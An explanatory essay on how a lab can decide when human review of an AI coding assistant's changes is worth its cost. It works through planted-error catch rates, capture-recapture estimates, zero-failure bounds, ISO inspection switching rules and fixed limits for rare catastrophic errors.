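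The AI could also review changes first, and the lab would then have to decide whether to keep the human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth its cost, because agents leave fewer errors to find. If Opus catches 53% of the errors in the first group, about 2.4% of changes still contain one. A person who catches 60% of those errors saves about $280 per review, but one who catches 20% saves only about $95. So human review could fail to be worth its cost even for the expensive changes, if people mostly miss the same errors as the AI. Before it drops human review, a lab should measure what share of the errors missed by the AI its own reviewers catch.

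### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. Gerald Weinberg described the practice in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Computer Programming* as a way to train and motivate programmers. The idea came from an air-defence system that used false signals to keep radar operators alert. Engineers later used it to estimate how many real bugs remained.

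Suppose the lab plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The interval comes from Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method, which finds the catch rates under which a result like 12 out of 20 would not be too surprising. The method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find each planted error and that finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding the others.

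That interval is wide, but it is narrow enough for the main decision. Across the whole range, reviewing a $20,000 change saves between about $360 and $810, and reviewing a $1,000 change saves between $18 and $41. Either way, the lab would review the $20,000 changes and skip the $1,000 ones. It needs a more precise figure only for close decisions, such as whether to add a third review. If reviews found 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would shrink to about 50–70%.

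The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones. If the assistant's real mistakes are wrong units but the planted ones are misspelled variable names, the measured catch rate will be too high. It is safest to take errors that once got past the lab's own checks and plant them in new changes.

Reviewers also shouldn't be able to guess that they are being tested. Planting 20 errors in one month's 40 expensive changes would put one in every second change, and reviewers would notice. Three or four a month for half a year would be less obvious. A program should stop any change with a planted error from being merged, in case the reviewer misses it.

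Once the lab knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can estimate its error rate from ordinary reviews. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and find seven in 240 changes, the changes contained about 12 errors, or a rate of 5%. Because seven is a small number, the estimate could easily be off by half.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A lab can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The first reviewer found ten of the second's 15, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the errors, and she found 20, there must be about 30:

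total errors = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied the idea to software inspections in 1992.

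The formula assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers miss errors independently of each other. If there were ten more errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 20, 15 and ten, and the estimate would still be five remaining errors when the true number was 15. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers split the work and look for different things, because they will find few of the same errors however good they are.

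Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive two years later. They simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of conditions and asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. A version by Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples, did better than never inspecting again. For this example it gives

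(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

The two findings are compatible, since an inaccurate estimate can still show that a document needs another check. The lab should treat the five remaining errors as a probable minimum.

The method works best on one large piece of work with many errors. At a 5% error rate, it takes 600 changes to produce 30 errors, and the lab takes 15 months to make that many of its most expensive changes. A lab with fewer errors would do better to plant some.

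### When a sample contains no errors

The 3 ÷ n rule for tests that all pass also applies to reviews. If a lab checks 300 random changes and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean results only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

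The simple rule assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out. The lab must also choose the changes at random from the work it wants to judge, because 300 clean changes to reports reveal little about motor controls. The rule also assumes that the check finds every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before they believe a count of zero. If the lab's reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the limit after 300 clean reviews is 1% ÷ 0.60, or about 1.7%.

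A lab can also go wrong by using an upper limit on the error rate in a cost calculation. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing a $20,000 change would save $120, so the lab would keep reviewing. But 1% is close to the highest rate that fits the data. If all rates had seemed equally likely beforehand, and the check misses nothing, the expected rate after 300 clean results would be 1 in 302, and a review would save about $40.

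Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way. They recommend starting from what one already knows, such as the previous model's error rate, and using the whole range of plausible values. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when people combine several upper limits. If a lab combines the highest plausible error rate, the highest plausible cost and the lowest plausible catch rate, the result will describe a situation that is unlikely to occur.

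### When to check more or less

Factories have long used rules for changing how closely they inspect batches of goods. The current standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant to protect customers when quality falls and let producers save on inspection when quality stays good. The thresholds below come from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, which may follow an earlier edition.

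| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Discontinue inspection |
| Normal | A score based on past results reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |

A factory qualifies for reduced inspection only after a long good record, and loses it after a single failed batch. A lab should be just as slow to reduce checking and as quick to restore it, because a few unnecessary reviews usually do less harm than a month of undetected faults.

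The invented lab could treat ten random changes a month from the $1,000 group as a batch, and fail the batch if reviewers find two or more errors. At the assumed 5% error rate and 60% catch rate, a batch would fail in about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 20%, enough to make full review worthwhile, a batch would fail in about 34% of months. Waiting for two failures could then take half a year, by which time the lab may well be using another model. The lab would do better to review another 20 changes as soon as one batch fails.

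The ISO standard covers goods from one producer and one production process, and a factory with several processes has to apply it to each separately. For a lab, a new model version is in effect a new process, so the assistant's good record should start again from zero. The record should also restart when the assistant takes on a new kind of task, such as controlling a furnace after a year of writing reliable web pages.

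Some of what the lab has learned can still hold after a change. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding what an AI system may do, gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. When one component changes, only the evidence that depends on it becomes invalid. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, but the idea is sensible. If the lab changed models, it would have to measure the error rate again at once, but its human reviewers' old catch rate would remain a fair guess until a new round of planted errors.

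If reviewers become overloaded and catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, each review of a $20,000 change saves $300 instead of $600. The lab could add a second review, but two independent reviews at 30% catch 51% of errors for $200, while one careful review caught 60% for $100. The lab should therefore first reduce the reviewers' load or give the work to someone who knows the field. It should also check that the fall in the catch rate is real, because a drop from 12 of 20 planted errors in one half-year to seven of 20 in the next could still be chance.

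### Errors too costly to average

The calculation so far uses average costs, which can hide a rare disaster. An average of $20,000 per error could mean that every error costs about $20,000, or that 99 errors cost $10,000 each and one costs $1,010,000. The expected saving is the same in both cases, but a small lab might not survive the $1,010,000 error.

Suppose each change to a furnace controller has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire that does $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $100 per change, so a review that catches 60% of such errors saves $60 and doesn't seem worth its cost. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same review saves $600. The lab can't tell which rate is right, because it would need about three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million, and its 300 clean samples can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

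Kaur shows how little testing helps with harms this rare. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a harm occurs at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 trials without harm would not halve the odds favouring the higher rate over the lower. A better test, such as having an expert deliberately try to make the controller overheat, can help more than a larger one. But if the expert fails to cause a fire, the lab still has no probability to put into its formula.

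Relying on averages also makes sense only if the lab can make up for a loss later. A company with $10 million can't recover from a $100 million fire by saving $60 on each of the next million changes. Some of the loss would also fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

For errors like this, the lab should set limits that no expected saving can override. In Srivastava's framework, for example, a prohibition can't be traded for business benefit, and a system with severe or irreversible consequences stays in the strictest class even if it has good safeguards.

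For the furnace, the limit could be a relay that cuts the power above a fixed temperature, whatever the control program commands. The assistant should not have permission to change the relay's setting, and two named people should approve any change that affects it. The relay will sometimes stop a legitimate experiment, and the approvals will delay urgent work. The relay can also fail, so someone should trip it at regular intervals and confirm that the power goes off.
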